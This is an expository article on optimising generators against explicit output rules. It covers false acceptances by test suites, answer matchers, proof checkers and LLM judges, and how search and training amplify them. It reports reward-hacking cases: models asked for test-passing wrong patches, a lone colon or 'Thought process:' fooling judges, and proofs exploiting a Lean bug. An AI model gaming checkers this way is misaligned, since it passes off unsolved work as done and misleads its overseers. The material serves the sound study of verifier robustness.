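# Optimising generators against explicit output rules, and how rule-based filters are exploited

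## Generators, output rules and the gap between them

Many automated systems combine a generator, which produces candidates such as paragraphs, programs or answers to sums, with an output rule, which is an explicit criterion defining which candidates are acceptable. The generator can be a language model, an evolutionary search that produces new designs from earlier ones, or a program synthesiser, which is software that searches for a program that meets a given specification. The output rule can be a format requirement, a list of banned content or a set of tests. The program or model that applies the rule to an output is the checker, though many researchers call it a verifier.

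People build systems this way because checking a candidate takes much less work than finding one that passes, as *Narcissus* (2026) notes for program synthesis from examples. A checker that runs in a fraction of a second lets a generator make thousands of attempts without anyone reading them. But the rule then stands in for a reader, and it only approximates the intended property, which is the property its author wanted outputs to have.

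### A program that has to pass its tests

Suppose someone wants a program that turns a full name into a formal one, and gives a program synthesiser a single test: for the input "Richard Feynman", the program must return "Mr Feynman". *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to point out that the synthesiser might respond with a program that prints "Mr Feynman" whatever the input. The checker runs the program, finds that the result matches the expected string and accepts it. An output like this, which passes the checker but lacks the intended property, is an accepted error, or false positive.

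Accepted errors can be subtler than that. Pu and colleagues also describe an earlier system whose designers made it avoid constant strings. Its program passed its only test, but it built the "r" of "Mr" from the "r" in "Richard", so it returned "Ms Wolfram" for "Stephen Wolfram".

The checker can also make the opposite error and reject an acceptable output, which is called a false rejection or false negative. A program that returned "Mr. Feynman", with a full stop, would satisfy most people who asked for a formal name, but a character-by-character comparison would reject it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, gives an arithmetical example in which a checker that matches strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, although they are the same number.

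The person who wanted the program decides whether the full stop matters. The number of errors depends on this choice of intended property. If the person writing a mathematics rule wants valid reasoning as well as a right final answer, then, as Gupta and Joshi remark, a right answer reached through faulty steps becomes an accepted error.

More tests narrow the gap but usually don't close it. A test suite pairs certain inputs with expected outputs and leaves every other input open, which is why *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) calls such suites typically inadequate as a complete specification of a program's behaviour. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a paper on drawing many samples from one model, contrasts unit tests with proof checkers, which are more comprehensive. Even a proof checker leaves a gap. The core of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, certifies that a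 proof establishes a formal statement but, as Gupta and Joshi observe, not that the statement captures the problem its author had in mind.

Pu and colleagues give a case small enough to enumerate. The possible concepts are the ten unbroken segments that fit on a row of four cells, and the speaker has in mind the segment that covers the two middle cells. She gives two examples, each showing that one of the middle cells is filled. Four segments satisfy both examples: the intended one, the two that also extend to one edge, and the one that fills the row. A generator that follows only the rule has a one in four chance of choosing correctly. Two more examples, marking the end cells as empty, would leave only the intended segment. The speaker can rule out every alternative here because there are only ten concepts to list, but nobody could do the same for all the programs that return "Mr Feynman"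 for "Richard Feynman".

Several research communities ran into this gap separately and gave it different names. In automatic program repair, where a system alters faulty code until it passes its tests, Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, call a patch "plausible" if it passes every test and "correct" only if it has no latent or newly introduced defects. Others in that field call a patch "overfitting" if it suits the given tests too closely to work elsewhere. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that term for behaviour that meets an objective's literal wording but misses the outcome its designer intended. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call any incorrect response that the checker accepts a "hack", however it came about.

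That last usage is useful because it doesn't imply cunning. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) studies patches that language models wrote for open-source projects. Its categories of incorrect code include the partial fix, which repairs only some of the places that need repair, and the empty patch, which changes nothing. An empty patch will pass any test suite that never triggers the bug.

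### A thousand outputs

In a hypothetical example, a generator writes 1,000 programs, of which 200 have the intended property and 800 lack it. The tests accept 190 of the good programs and 40 of the bad ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 190 | 10 (false rejections) | 200 |
| Bad outputs | 40 (accepted errors) | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The tests wrongly reject 10 of the 200 good programs and wrongly accept 40 of the 800 bad ones, an error rate of 5% in each case. But someone who uses only the accepted programs (the first column) will find that 40 of the 230, or 17%, are bad. Unlike the 5%, this figure depends on what share of the generator's programs are bad. A weaker generator might write 20 good programs and 980 bad ones. At the same error rates, the tests would accept 19 of the good programs and 49 of the bad ones, so 72% of the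 accepted programs would be bad.

Long and Rinard report that among candidate patches for real software defects, wrong patches that pass all the tests are typically orders of magnitude more common than correct ones.

When a process optimises only for acceptance, the 40 and the 190 count equally. Moya and colleagues set this out formally for a language model in training. Training maximises the probability of acceptance, averaged over prompts and responses. That probability is the sum of two parts, the probability that a response is accepted and correct and the probability that it is accepted and incorrect, and the objective depends only on the sum. In the table the parts are 19% and 4%, which make 23%. A changed generator with parts of 10% and 20% would reach 30%. It would count as an improvement by this measure, even though it would write about half as many correct accepted programs.

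The kind of accepted output the process finds therefore depends on which kind is easier to reach. A program that prints a constant takes one line, whereas one that handles names properly must cope with middle names, double surnames and people who are not "Mr". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, states that exploiting a loophole in a quantitative measure is often functionally simpler than achieving the outcome the experimenter wanted. For some rules, however, the good solution is also the short one, and the accepted errors depend on coincidences that a search would rarely hit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, quantify reachability by multiplying how often a generator produces a pattern by how often the checker wrongly accepts it.

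The 40 also matter more than their number suggests because a test suite's errors are repeatable. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), false positives in test suites belong to particular tasks and persist, whereas studies of noisy rewards usually assume random flips that change with every attempt. If a checker passed one bad program in twenty at random, a search could learn nothing from those errors, because a program that passed once would probably fail the next time. The program that prints "Mr Feynman", however, will pass its test every time, and so will close variants of it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses the term "structured false-positive regions" for whole families of wrong outputs that one fault in a checker lets through. A search or a trained generator has an exploit once it can repeatedly produce members of such a family.

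### Four ways of joining a rule to a generator

How far the 40 can grow depends on what the system does with the verdict. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) sorts methods by whether they use no verifier, consult one after generation, or consult one during it. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) distinguishes a verifier that picks among samples from one that supplies the reward in training. Four arrangements cover most cases, ordered here from least to most influence on what the generator proposes.

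Filtering has the least effect on the generator, because the system discards rejected outputs and the generator goes on proposing as before. The table then shows what the user receives. If the generator writes 10,000 programs instead of 1,000, the user can expect about 2,300 accepted programs, about 400 of them wrong, and the share of accepted programs that are wrong remains 17%.

Picking the best of many requires a score, such as the number of tests passed or a mark from a model acting as judge. The system draws a batch of candidates and delivers the one with the highest score. If the checker can only pass or fail an output, the accepted candidates tie, and choosing among them at random amounts to filtering. The generator is unchanged, but the user receives an extreme member of the batch, and extremes behave differently from typical cases. The essay *Optimization Amplifies* illustrates this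 with numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, while the largest of a million draws almost certainly exceeds it. Errors too rare to matter in a random sample can therefore make up most of the top-scoring candidates. Iyengar (2026) shows in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a random choice among accepted candidates is correct as often as accepted candidates are on average, whereas the top-scoring candidate in a large enough batch is correct as often as candidates at the very top of the scale are. The second rate may be higher or lower than the first, depending on whether the highest scores go to correct outputs or to incorrect ones.

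In direct search, the checker's earlier verdicts shape each new proposal. The system changes a candidate, checks it again, and keeps changes that the checker accepts or scores higher. *Herb.jl* (2025), a paper on a software library for program synthesis, describes a stochastic version that starts with some program and repeatedly replaces parts of it with newly sampled ones, guided by a scoring function. The table no longer describes the process, since a long chain of small improvements can produce programs that would never have appeared among the original thousand. The same procedure applied to a classifier produces adversarial examples, which are inputs that the classifier's designers would say it misclassifies.

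Training on the verdicts is the most far-reaching method because it changes the generator itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used method for language models, each response earns a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make accepted responses more probable. A direct search yields a single candidate, but training affects everything the generator produces afterwards, including outputs that no checker will examine.

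Builders often combine these arrangements, for instance by training on a test suite and then filtering with the same suite. The filter then adds little protection against exploits learned in training, since an exploit that earned reward from the suite will also pass the filter. A held-back check avoids this particular problem because builders never use its results to select, guide or train the generator. The essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a looser distinction, between training a model against a test and using the test only to validate the model, since developers can still use validation results to decide which model to keep.

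### What a pass is worth

In all four arrangements, the question is when passing the rule remains evidence of the intended property. In the table it is evidence, because good programs pass 95% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time, which makes a pass 19 times as likely from a good program. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a program is good by 19, from 1:4 to 4.75:1, which equals the ratio of 190 to 40.

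The weak point in this calculation is the 5%. It is an average over the bad programs that this generator happened to write, 760 that the tests always reject and 40 that they always accept, rather than a fixed property of the tests. If a search or a round of training shifts the generator until all its bad programs resemble the 40, every bad program will pass the same tests. Good programs will still fail one time in twenty, perhaps over a full stop, so a pass will then be very slight evidence that the program is bad.

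Krakovna and colleagues note that a designer of search algorithms, judging only by the stated objective, would count such a result as a success. The fault lies in the specification, and it matters more when the algorithm is more capable, because a very good algorithm may use a slight error in the specification to find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would have missed. Tests that are sound evidence about a weak generator's programs can therefore be poor evidence about a strong one's.

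## Writing the rule and measuring what it wrongly accepts

The 5% in the last calculation came from a hypothetical table. The rate for a real checker has to be measured, and it depends a good deal on the kind of checker. Researchers usually report two ratios. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that have the intended property, so false acceptances lower it. Recall is the share of outputs with the intended property that the checker accepts, so false rejections lower it. In the table of 1,000 programs, precision was 83% (190 of 230) and recall was 95% (190 of 200).

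### Answer matching and test suites

A checker for mathematics usually extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers of this type. They took 1,000 questions from each of four collections of mathematics problems, had language models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label the responses as right or wrong. Human labellers agreed closely with GPT-4o on a sample of 1,000 responses.

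On the responses of one strong model, all three checkers had a precision above 99%, but their recall averaged only 86%, falling to 78% on a particularly hard collection and below 60% on general science questions. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, including this one, gives the average recall on mathematics as 86% to 93%. The rejected answers were often right but in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the reference was "3 hours". Recall also fell as the models became stronger, because the rules handled the answers to harder questions badly.

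Answer matching can still accept wrong answers, for example when its numerical tolerance is too loose. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. When the reference answer was 10,000 or more, the checker accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000. It accepted none when the reference was smaller.

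Test suites tend to err in the opposite direction, accepting incorrect programs because they leave some inputs untested. HumanEval is a set of small programming problems, and Gupta and Joshi report that expanding its tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates by as much as 28.9%.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, deliberately looked for wrong patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, models repair real faults in open-source Python projects, and a repair counts if it passes the tests. For each of 49 tasks, Rajan gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the description of the fault, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, which is the developers' own fix. Rajan asked the model for up to three patches that would pass the tests without fixing the fault. Rajan then ran the patches and compared each passing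 one with the gold patch, line by line and by running both on the same inputs.

On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch. One patch set the variables for an encrypted connection only for the exact file names that appear in the tests. The first version of the study reported 14 tasks (28.6%), and Gupta and Joshi's survey still gives 28.5%. Rajan lowered the study's count after finding that on three of the 14 tasks, the only "exploits" that passed were the correct fix.

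The revised figure may be too high, because a patch that differs from the gold patch may be a valid alternative. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the fault description lowers it to 4 tasks, or 8.2%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger attacker, succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks with the same instructions, averaged over three runs, or 21.8% on the stricter count. These percentages are shares of tasks on which at least one differing patch passed, so they aren't directly comparable with the 5% in the table, which is a share of outputs.

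Tests can reject correct work too. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Language models seem prone to writing such tests. Rajan had a model write new tests to catch the exploits, and of the 105 that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on the family it belongs to.

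### Schemas and proofs

A schema check tests the form of an output, for instance whether it is a valid record in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with all the required fields. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, sort instructions by whether code can check them. Code can check whether items are in order, a structure is complete, or a required or prohibited element is present, but not whether the tone is cheerful or the text serves the intent of the request. A schema that only requires a date will accept a complete calendar entry with the wrong date. The check will also reject a correct entry with a polite sentence in front of it if the output must be a JSON record and nothing else.

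Su and colleagues' system uses a language model to extract the constraints from an instruction and write code to check them where possible. This saves labour, but if the model misreads the instruction, the code will consistently apply a faulty rule.

Proof checkers have the same weakness. Barring software faults, Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, correctly determines whether a proof establishes the formal statement. Errors enter earlier, when someone translates the problem from ordinary language, because the kernel has no access to the original. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero gives zero. An author who expects ordinary arithmetic can therefore write a statement that means something other than what they intended, without Lean reporting an error.

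*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found many faults of this kind in five collections of Lean problems. One exercise left out the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. Another problem asked for an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but its formal version contained only the inequality. A third had contradictory assumptions, which made the proof trivial because anything follows from a contradiction.

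Their automated checks raised 4,833 findings across 13 published versions of the five collections. Most are warnings that a person would have to judge individually, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. For 398 findings, the checks also produced a certificate that a machine can verify, such as a counterexample. Unsound axioms in one collection account for 199 of those. The versions overlap, so neither total is an error rate.

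Faulty statements produce both kinds of error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with certified faults that made them impossible to prove, and corrected them by hand. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. With the faulty statements, the check would have rejected a valid solution to any of the 20 intended problems. When a statement is weaker than the problem, an easy proof passes although the problem remains unsolved. This happened when an automated system called Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

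The software around the kernel can fail as well. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's ordinary check. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write proofs, relied on this bug.

### Models as judges

When a rule would be too rigid, builders often use a language model to judge whether a response matches the reference. The model can recognise equivalent answers that rules miss, but it tends to accept too many wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi give figures from one study of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Another model in the survey was an exception,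 accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

Judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the reference answer and one of ten empty responses, each a blank space, a single punctuation mark or a stock opening such as "Thought process:". On questions from mixed subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted a lone colon 77.2% of the time, GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" 28.9% of the time, and Claude 4 accepted each of the ten at most 4.1% of the time.

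These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Models of similar age differ so widely that a builder can't infer much about one judge from another. Zhao and colleagues found that larger judges were often more vulnerable. Training a model specifically to verify answers doesn't guarantee safety. One such model accepted a single blank space as the answer to 66.8% of the questions in a mathematics set.

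Huang and colleagues tried 13 patterns of this kind, including gibberish and stray symbols, on a range of judges. Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to mislead, perhaps because a planted phrase can steer the reasoning. xVerify-3B, a judge trained to return only the verdict, accepted at most 1.1% of responses for any of the six representative patterns they report, while a specialised judge that reasons first accepted up to 28.5%.

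### Listing what is forbidden or what is allowed

Much of this pattern depends on how a rule treats outputs that its author didn't foresee. A rule that lists what is forbidden and accepts everything else will pass unforeseen bad outputs, while a rule that lists what is allowed and rejects everything else will fail unforeseen good ones. Answer matching is close to an allowed list, because it accepts one answer in a limited number of spellings. A test suite is more like a forbidden list, because it rules out wrong results on certain inputs and permits any behaviour on the rest.

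A rule that lists forbidden flaws can miss some of them, as code analysers show. CodeQL searches programs for known kinds of flaw, for instance by tracing whether untrusted data can reach a dangerous operation. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) tests whether CodeQL still reports a flaw after a change that could occur in routine maintenance and that leaves the flaw in place. If the report disappears, the paper calls the change a "silencing rewrite". Such a change need not be intended to deceive the analyser. CodeQL would also have missed the flaw if the program had been written that way from the start, so someone using it as an output rule would accept that program.

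Lean also provides an example of an allowed list. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so a prover that can add its own axioms can "prove" anything. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe comparator, a tool from the Lean community that checks each proof against a conservative set of permitted axioms. Any proof that uses an axiom outside the set fails, so the tool's designers didn't have to predict which axioms someone might add. The tool also disallows native_decide, a command that settles a claim by running compiled code and so requires trust in the whole compiler. This means that it rejects even correct proofs that use the command.

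How many good outputs an allowed list rejects depends on how varied the good outputs are. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* ran two existing mathematics checkers on 100 cases, 40 of them correct. Math-Verify accepted all 40, plus 10 wrong ones in which the right number appeared somewhere in the text without a clearly marked final answer. The other checker, which required a marked final answer, accepted only the 40 correct ones. All ten lost acceptances were errors by the paper's own definition, so this comparison shows no loss of correct answers, although the paper treats the drop from 50 acceptances to 40 as part of a trade-off. Any wrongful rejections would be among correct answers in formats that the 40 cases didn't include. Xin's data include such answers, and Math-Verify in its default configuration rejected 37.2% of those that differed from the reference only by harmless changes to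 spacing and punctuation.

If a rule rejects good outputs because of their format, the builder can tell the generator which format to use. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that learned during training to put its answers in the box its checker required. False rejections can therefore become rarer without any change to the rule, whereas wrongly accepted outputs become more common once a search selects for them. This is a good reason to prefer an allowed list wherever the builder can describe acceptable outputs, as with proofs, numbers and structured records. An allowed list helps little with prose, because nobody can list the acceptable paragraphs. Rules for prose mostly ban words or topics instead, and they miss paraphrases that aren't on the list.

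### Testing a checker before attaching a generator

A builder can learn a lot about a checker without running a generator against it, most easily by submitting outputs known to be good, such as the reference answers. Rajan dropped one of the first 50 SWE-bench tasks because its gold patch failed in his set-up.

One way to get known-bad outputs is to damage good ones. Rajan did this for 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark whose graders check scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. He damaged the reference outputs in ways such as rescaling numbers, shuffling rows or cutting files short, then ran the 780 damaged files through the real graders. For 35 tasks, the grader accepted no clearly wrong output. Four graders accepted outputs whose numbers were off by more than the stated precision. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum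 value of each table, so it gave full marks to a file whose locations had been replaced by "not a number".

When Rajan had a language model attack the same benchmark, it found none of those five faults. The two methods complement each other because an attacker looks for shortcuts, while systematic damage exposes tolerances that are too wide and fields that the grader never reads.

The bad examples used to test a rule have to actually be bad. When Rajan asked the attacking model for wrong patches and withheld the gold patch, 28 of the 91 patches that passed matched the gold patch. This was presumably because the shortest patch that passes is often the correct fix, or because the model had memorised it.

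The builder can find false rejections by rewriting good outputs without changing their meaning and checking whether the verdict changes. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Xin applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers. Some preserve the meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction as a decimal, and others change it, such as adding 1 to the answer. Because the transformation determines the correct verdict in advance, Xin could collect 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations without anyone having to label the results.

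Acceptance of equivalent answers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. For Math-Verify's default configuration, 93.0% of such failures came from spacing and punctuation, although earlier work had attributed them to the difficulty of parsing mathematical notation. For example, an expression could pass on its own but fail with a full stop after it, which is easy to fix once someone notices it.

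Xin also counted how often a checker returned no verdict because it crashed, ran out of time or couldn't read the input. One checker gave a verdict on only 87.3% of the equivalent answers but was right about every one it judged. Its problem was the parser, so improving its equivalence rules would not have helped with these answers. The same checker accepts 10,001 for 10,000, so its perfect accuracy on the equivalent answers it judged doesn't show that it rejects wrong ones. If a builder counts crashes as rejections, a checker that crashes on every wrong answer will appear to have caught them all.

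The rewrites need checking too. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test based on the assumption that spaces at the end of a file in YAML, another format for structured data, are harmless. In certain text blocks they change the content, so the test raised false alarms. The problem is bigger for natural language. For *JevBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions, a language model proposed 1,697 rewrites, including paraphrases, translations and negations, and 823 were left after two rounds of review by models.

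Fuzzing automates the search for wrong verdicts by generating large numbers of odd or faulty inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies it to checkers for arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) and short programs. The procedure has five stages:

1. Define tasks, each with a prompt, a correct answer and a specification.
2. Generate outputs for each task by category of fault, for example a tool call with a duplicate field or a program that handles only the visible tests.
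3. Run every output through two checkers, one with deliberate bugs and one stricter.
4. Save a record of each verdict.
5. Compute the error rates from the saved records alone.

The most informative cases are those that the buggy checker accepts and the strict one rejects, because each reveals a missing check. Over ten runs, the buggy checkers accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict checkers accepted none. These rates don't indicate how common such bugs are in practice, since the bugs were planted and the strict versions were written to fix them. The stepwise results in the table are more useful, showing how many of 500 wrong tool calls were accepted as requirements were added to the checker one at a time.

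| Requirement added | Wrong tool calls accepted (of 500) |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| Tool name is correct | 374 |
| Field values are correct | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Output is exactly one JSON object | 0 |

Checking the values made the largest difference here. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest. For programs, the checker improved most when it stopped accepting printed text as a result and began running hidden tests.

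The paper also reports a test of jsonschema, a widely used schema validator, on 80 faulty tool calls. The validator accepted none of them, but it also failed to parse any, so the result doesn't show whether it would reject a call that parses but has the wrong content.

Finally, a builder can have people judge the checker's verdicts on real outputs. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote a separate checker for each theorem. There were too many checkers to test with hand-written cases, so one researcher independently judged 177 outputs from models in training, of which the checkers had accepted 101 and rejected 76. The audit traced no error to a faulty checker. Checkers written by a model can evidently be reliable, at least for tasks as well defined as these.

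### Why an error rate from a fixed sample can be too low

An audit that finds no errors can still miss rare ones. If the 101 accepted outputs were a random sample, finding no errors among them would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 3% among accepted outputs. If one output in 1,000 is an accepted error, an audit of 500 random outputs has a 61% chance of containing none. A generator that makes 5,000 attempts is almost certain to produce at least one, and a search that keeps whatever passes can build on it.

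A measured rate, like the 5% in the table, also depends on the mix of outputs in the sample. Xin's tolerant checker accepted 16% of all the wrong answers that were off by one, but it would accept none of them in a sample of small numbers and all of them in a sample of large ones.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* shows how quickly a search can increase the share of outputs that a buggy checker wrongly accepts. In the first round, 51.3% of the arithmetic cases, 88.8% of the tool calls and 53.3% of the programs passed the buggy checker but failed the strict one. The researchers kept those cases, varied them and tested again with the same checkers. After one such round, the figure was 100% for all three. This search had the advantage of using the strict checker to pick out the errors, but another search used only the buggy checker's rewards, and 81% of its arithmetic outputs were wrongly accepted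 in the final round. The candidates came from a fixed pool of templates, so a language model might take longer to find the same faults or might find others.

A judge that becomes more accurate on a fixed sample isn't necessarily harder for an optimiser to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained a small judge on labelled examples, which raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. Over the same training, its acceptance rate for wrong answers that began with a misleading phrase rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The labelled examples came from models' ordinary attempts at the problems, so they presumably contained few such phrases, and the accuracy figures couldn't reflect this change.

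The evidence is mixed. Gupta and Joshi say only that fixed-sample audits "may" understate how often a model in training will find accepted errors, and they note that no one has measured this directly. An attack can also overstate the danger from a particular generator. Before its extra training, Huang and colleagues' small judge accepted more than 20% of the responses for several attack patterns, but the model they trained against it never exploited those patterns, possibly because it was too weak to find them. Rajan advises naming the attacker beside the error rate and repeating the attack, since changing the attacker on the same 49 tasks raised the result from 22.4% to 57.8%.

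## Filtering outputs and picking the best of many

Because a filter leaves the generator unchanged, we can calculate the distribution of what the user receives from the generator's own distribution. Suppose the generator writes output y with probability a(y), and the checker accepts a share Z of everything the generator writes. If the system keeps drawing until an output passes, the probability that it delivers an accepted output y is a(y) on the first draw, (1 − Z)a(y) on the second, (1 − Z)²a(y) on the third, and so on. These terms add up to a(y)/Z.

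The result is the generator's distribution conditioned on acceptance. The filter makes every acceptable output more likely by the same factor, 1/Z, so their relative proportions don't change. If the generator writes a sound program twice as often as one that prints a constant, and both pass, the user also receives the sound one twice as often.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, add that the filtered distribution is the closest to the original generator of all distributions containing only acceptable outputs. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from p, where p is the new distribution and q the old one. For a filter, p/q is 1/Z for every output it delivers, so the divergence is log(1/Z). When the checker accepts 23% of outputs (Z = 0.23), this is about 1.5 nats, the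 unit used with natural logarithms.

### The share of accepted outputs that are good

Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted outputs that have the intended property:

P(good | accepted) = P(accepted | good) × P(good) / P(accepted)

In the table of 1,000 programs, the share of passing programs that are good is 0.95 × 0.20 / 0.23, which gives the 83% from before. If the same tests filter the output of a generator that writes only 1% good programs, the share is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.059, or 16%. It falls because there are now 99 bad programs for every good one, even though the tests are just as good at telling them apart.

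The weaker generator is also more expensive to filter. If each draw passes with probability Z, the first acceptance takes 1/Z draws on average.

| | 20% of proposals good | 1% of proposals good |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and good | 19% | 0.95% |
| Accepted and bad | 4% | 4.95% |
| All accepted | 23% | 5.9% |
| Good share of accepted | 83% | 16% |
| Draws per accepted program | 4.3 | 17 |
| Draws per good accepted program | 5.3 | 105 |

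A second checker can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Passing these tests multiplies the odds that a program is good by 19, and *Odds Law* (2026) shows that such factors multiply when the checkers err independently on correct outputs and on incorrect ones. Two checkers of this quality would raise the weak generator's odds from 1:99 to about 3.6:1, so 78% of the programs that passed both would be good. The system would need about 87 draws for each program that passed both.

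Real checkers often make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking a majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the share of accepted answers that were correct barely changed. The judges' disagreements were more useful on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions the system answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points.

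### Retrying until something passes

If the system stops after N draws and returns nothing when none has passed, it delivers a good output with probability

(good share of accepted) × (1 − (1 − Z)^N)

The second factor is the chance that at least one output passes. For the stronger generator in the table, the result is 19% with one draw, 54% with four and 77% with ten, and it then levels off at 83%. For the weaker one, it levels off at 16%. More draws make an acceptance more likely, but they don't change the share of accepted outputs that are good. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) therefore measures a checker's benefit as that share minus the generator's unaided success rate. The benefit is 63 percentage points for the stronger generator and 15 for the weaker.

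That holds for a single task, but when tasks differ in difficulty, retrying changes which tasks contribute to the accepted set. For example, 20% of a generator's programs might be good on each of 100 easy tasks and 1% on each of 100 hard ones, with the same tests throughout.

| Draws allowed per task | Tasks with an accepted program (of 200) | Share of those programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
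| 1 | 29 | 31% |
| 10 | 138 | 39% |
| 100 | 200 | 51% |

Easy tasks soon get a program that passes and need no more draws, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks. Of the programs that first pass after the tenth draw, 76% are wrong. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the seventh draw is the last worth making, even if draws use no resources.

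Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in language models of the time. On HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of small programming problems, they used the original tests as the checker and much larger test suites to decide whether an accepted program was correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of retries would have let them match it.

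Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each incorrect program that was accepted. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. With smaller penalties, the best number varied widely and was much higher for some models, which they could not explain. Most of the gap between weak and strong models came from tasks with poor tests, so the result depends on these test suites as well as the models.

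Later work found that in mathematics, too, accepted responses are more often wrong when a problem takes more attempts. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) drew up to eight responses per problem from the model Qwen3-8B and checked them by answer matching. Three mathematicians with doctorates then reviewed 300 accepted responses, 100 from each of three groups of problems. They judged 28% wrong where the first two responses included a pass and a failure, 35% where the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where the first pass came on the fifth to eighth.

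These rates are far above the error rates of answer matching in the last section, probably because the mathematicians also judged the reasoning. The paper's examples include right answers with no valid derivation. The first group leaves out problems where both responses passed, which are presumably the easiest, so 28% is not the rate on easy problems. When two language models judged larger samples, the rates also rose but were much lower, going from 12% to 24% with one model and from 7% to 13% with the other.

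Rao and colleagues explain the rise by arguing that repeated failure is evidence that the generator rarely solves the problem. The less often it solves the problem, the more likely an eventual pass is to be a mistake. Their proof assumes that the checker accepts every correct response and a fixed share of wrong ones.

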